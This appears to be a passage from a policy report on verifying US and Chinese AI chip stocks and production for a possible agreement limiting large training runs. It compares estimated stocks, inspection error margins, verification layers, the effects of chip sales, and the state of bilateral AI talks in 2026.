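> 1,000 wafers × 65 dies × 0.7 ÷ 2 = about 23,000 chips a month

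Each chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so the plant would add the equivalent of roughly 680,000 H100s a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire output for 2026 is equivalent to about 860,000 H100s. Production in the United States could be a tiny part of the American total and still be nearly as large as China's.

Better technology also makes each missing wafer more serious. On these assumptions, 5,000 H100-equivalents would take about 90 Blackwell wafers, or 260 to 460 wafers of Ascend 950 dies at a Chinese fab. Inspectors would therefore have to count wafers more accurately in Arizona than in Shanghai to give the same assurance.

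When production in Arizona began, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which left a second set of records outside the United States. That may not last, because the American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona that is due to open in 2028. Once American plants can make a complete AI chip, Beijing will lose those foreign records, just as Washington is losing Samsung's records of Huawei's memory.

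TSMC's head office in Taiwan would presumably still have production data from Arizona, but Intel has no foreign parent. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in 2025 and also pays it to make chips for the armed forces. Chinese officials may therefore doubt the independence of Intel's books about as much as US officials doubt that of Huawei's.

Chinese fabs supply about half of the chips in China, while American fabs supply a far smaller share of the chips in the United States. This difference is one of degree, because inspectors will have to go inside either country's fabs to certify that it has fewer than a few thousand hidden chips.

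### The American stock is several times larger

The larger American stock of chips, however, makes the same percentage error more serious. If China has the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s, and if that is 14 percent of the American total, as Bernstein estimated for 2025, the United States has about 13.6 million. A 1 percent error would then be equivalent to 19,000 H100s in China and 136,000 in the United States. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of their rated speed, 136,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, while 19,000 would need about five months.

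The table shows the largest error in each country's stock that would fit within a given limit.

| Limit on hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | China, 1.9 million | United States, 13.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.26% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.7% |

A limit of 5,000 H100-equivalents looks out of reach for the United States too, even if the sellers' records are excellent. To meet it, inspectors could leave at most one H100-equivalent in every 2,700 unaccounted for. A limit of 100,000 might work for both countries, because lists of serial numbers could plausibly bring the American error below 0.7 percent.

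If the aim is to prevent training runs of a particular size, the limit on missing chips has to be the same number of H100-equivalents for both countries. Allowing each the same percentage would let seven times as much computing power go missing in the United States as in China, and China would have good reason to refuse.

The ratio of seven to one is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one, and projects little change through 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, which fits both ratios.

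The gap in new production is much wider. In June 2026, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith argued for tighter export controls and cited estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP expects Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 (the B300 is one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips), against 6.89 million for the United States. Since TSMC makes most of the dies in Taiwan, the American figure must count chips designed by American companies, wherever they are made. One percent of that figure is 68,900, more than IFP's lower estimate for Huawei's total output.

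Epoch AI finds a similar gap. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory. These sources agree that China is far behind but disagree on how much computing power it produces. IFP's range is equivalent to about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output implies at least twice as many.

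Many of the chips in IFP's American total will go to other countries, so only part of a 1 percent error in that total would belong in the American balance. Even so, China has as much reason as the United States to ask for precise counts.

### Whether other evidence could fill the gap

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could monitor each other's chips if they acted soon. Their draft agreement would make the two countries the only initial members of an executive council and would support each government's own efforts to check the other. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments delay, the more likely the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are to loosen.

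That warning is usually easy to apply to China, which has new scanners and memory plants, but it also applies to the United States, where subsidies are spreading production from Taiwan to Arizona and Texas. In seeking secure supplies, each government is making its own chips harder for the other to count.

Baker and colleagues rely less on any single source of evidence, describing six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance alone if states fully implemented it, with the others adding redundancy.

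Devices can monitor only the chips that somebody has attached them to, so detecting a hidden stock would depend mostly on the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. They say that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught.

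These layers may also fail together. If each independently has a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden stock, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. But if the staff are so loyal that nobody blows the whistle or slips up in an interview, those two layers count as one, and the chance falls to 75 percent. A small operation would lower it further. Fifty trusted engineers could divert wafers from a declared fab, whereas a secret fab might need a thousand staff.

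The three layers also would not work equally well in both countries. A Chinese engineer who exposed a hidden programme would risk far more than an American who went to a newspaper or a member of Congress, so whistleblowing would help Beijing more than Washington. But an American programme might still not leak, because the United States has many people with security clearances who are used to keeping secrets for decades. Washington, for its part, probably has better satellites, and it has partners in the countries that supply China's chipmaking machines.

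Cankaya, another verification researcher, leaves secret data centres out of his design and regards them as an important but mainly political problem. He is partly right, because no instrument can force a government to open a building. But measuring a fab's yield is a technical problem, and inspectors would still have to do it after a political agreement let them in.

Companies building verification equipment have made a similar choice. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools that could prove, for example, that a set of chips is running existing models and not training new ones. Amodo would add intelligence, whistleblowers and audits to cover what the tools can't prove. It sells hardware engineering, so it has an interest in the field's growth, but the pilots it describes are real. Amodo's own pilot uses a rack of Nvidia H200s, and Lucid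 Computing is letting a government-funded team attack a system built around H100s. Treating both countries equally would require the same tests on Huawei's Ascend chips, which make up much of China's stock.

Chinese scholars quoted in the press have mostly discussed whether Washington wants an equal arrangement. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says the United States seems to want to manage AI's risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Global Times is a state newspaper, but American officials say much the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve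 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If Beijing thinks an agreement would keep it in second place, it will see an American inspector at SMIC as being there to enforce that ranking. Scher and colleagues expect the opposite objection in Washington, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and wide adoption than about reaching human-level AI first. If so, China would lose less than the United States from a ban on the largest training runs, as long as Chinese companies could keep using their chips for everything else.

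### What equal treatment would cost each side

The most direct remedy is for both countries to admit inspectors to their fabs on the same terms, but they would face different risks. TSMC's process is well ahead of SMIC's, so a Chinese engineer could learn more in Arizona than an American could in Shanghai, while SMIC would have more to fear from new sanctions. The parties could use inspectors from third countries and let each side reject individuals, as states can with IAEA inspectors. But most people who understand advanced fabs well enough to detect cheating have worked for companies with a stake in the result.

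A joint body that held both sides' records would do more to correct the imbalance in the first table. It could compare TSMC's and Samsung's sales with the American and Chinese registers, so Beijing would see the same foreign evidence as Washington. But each military could also use a complete register to locate the other's most important computers. The body could give the governments only totals and discrepancies, though they would then have to trust its staff.

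If both governments had to approve every inspection, either could block a visit to its own plants. A better rule would let each side order a fixed number of visits a year without the other's approval.

Annual caps on production would make the errors closer in size. If each country could make the equivalent of 500,000 H100s a year, a 1 percent error would be 5,000 for both. On the estimates above, Huawei would have to cut its output by about 40 percent and American chip designers would have to cut theirs by 97 percent. Washington would probably call that unfair. Beijing could reply that the United States would keep its existing stock and, if neither country retired any chips, would still have 16.1 million after five years at the cap, compared with China's 4.4 million.

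If the MIRI draft's halt at unmonitored fabs applied equally to both countries, it would cover TSMC's plants in Taiwan and Arizona as well as SMIC's. American designers would lose about 1.4 million H100-equivalents from a one-month delay, about twenty times what China would lose. China could exploit that difference by repeatedly objecting to the monitoring plan for a TSMC plant. The technical body would need a deadline for its decisions, and perhaps a right to approve temporary monitoring in the meantime.

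### Whether selling chips to China helps a verifier

American officials disagree about whether to sell AI chips to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales and that Bessent takes a harder line. President Trump said in November that he wanted China to have only older chips and could accept selling none. He added that China also makes chips and that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

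Selling Nvidia chips to China could help a verifier because each chip has a serial number and a seller outside China. If Chinese companies bought more of these chips, they might buy fewer Ascends, and the verifier would rely on SMIC's records for less of China's stock. The United States could also threaten to stop the sales if China broke an agreement. The argument against sales is that they would only add to China's stock while Chinese fabs kept growing, and that China could use a large legal stock for forbidden training if it ever withdrew.

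Which side is right depends on whether imports replace domestic production. Suppose China makes the equivalent of 860,000 H100s a year and inspectors miss 1 percent of them. Suppose also that Nvidia sells China 500,000 H200s, each about as fast as an H100, and inspectors miss 0.1 percent of those. Inspectors would miss the equivalent of about 9,100 H100s if the imports added to domestic production, but about 4,100 if they replaced it one for one.

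| Case | Made in China | Imported | Missed by inspectors | Total added to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 860,000 | 0 | 8,600 | 860,000 |
| Sales replace Chinese chips | 360,000 | 500,000 | 4,100 | 860,000 |
| Sales add to Chinese chips | 860,000 | 500,000 | 9,100 | 1,360,000 |

If every imported chip replaces a Chinese one, sales halve the number of missed chips. If imported chips replace none, the number of missed chips rises slightly and the stock grows by almost 60 percent more than it would have without the sales.

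The evidence from 2026 favours the last row. Huawei cannot meet the demand for its Ascend chips, so a company that buys H200s does not leave any of them unsold. Beijing has also held back imports of American chips. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. A government that is turning away permitted chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to let itself become dependent on Nvidia.

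Refusing to sell would not keep China from making chips either. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares today's controls with the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, which delayed the bloc's progress but did not prevent it from getting the technology. CNAS (2026) objects to losing chips to China because American AI companies already cannot get enough of them. It recommends location verification and stricter controls on memory, both of which would also help with counting chips.

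The chips China rents overseas are the easiest for a verifier to check, because they stay in countries such as Malaysia, where inspectors could count them from sellers' records. IFP had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres, and another 7 percent from smuggling. But the United States has just made rented chips harder to get. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

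The licences will improve the records in those five countries. They may also push Chinese companies towards domestic and smuggled chips, the two kinds inspectors would find hardest to count. Trump has suggested China might be able to buy Blackwells in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. By then, Chinese fabs should be making many more chips.

### Where the talks stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though apparently not about counting chips. On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has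 proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Less than a week later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council calls it the "AI" dialogue. Both announcements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November, but neither mentions inspections.

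Before the next summit, Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent then reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be. The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

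AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting, according to CNA. No published account of the talks since September mentions monitoring chip production. The leaders may have discussed it privately, but neither side has given any sign of that.

Most outside specialists expect little more than the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, says September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to be held back. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, adds that each country would first need its own system for making AI companies report incidents. Neither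 government could share information its own companies had not reported to it, and a chip register would have the same limitation.

Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's decision to compete with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing sees the US administration quarrelling over chips and does not know whom to talk to.

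Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could add counting data centres or imported chips to the dialogue without involving export controls. Chip production would be much harder to separate from export controls, because inspectors at SMIC would ask early on for a list of its machines.
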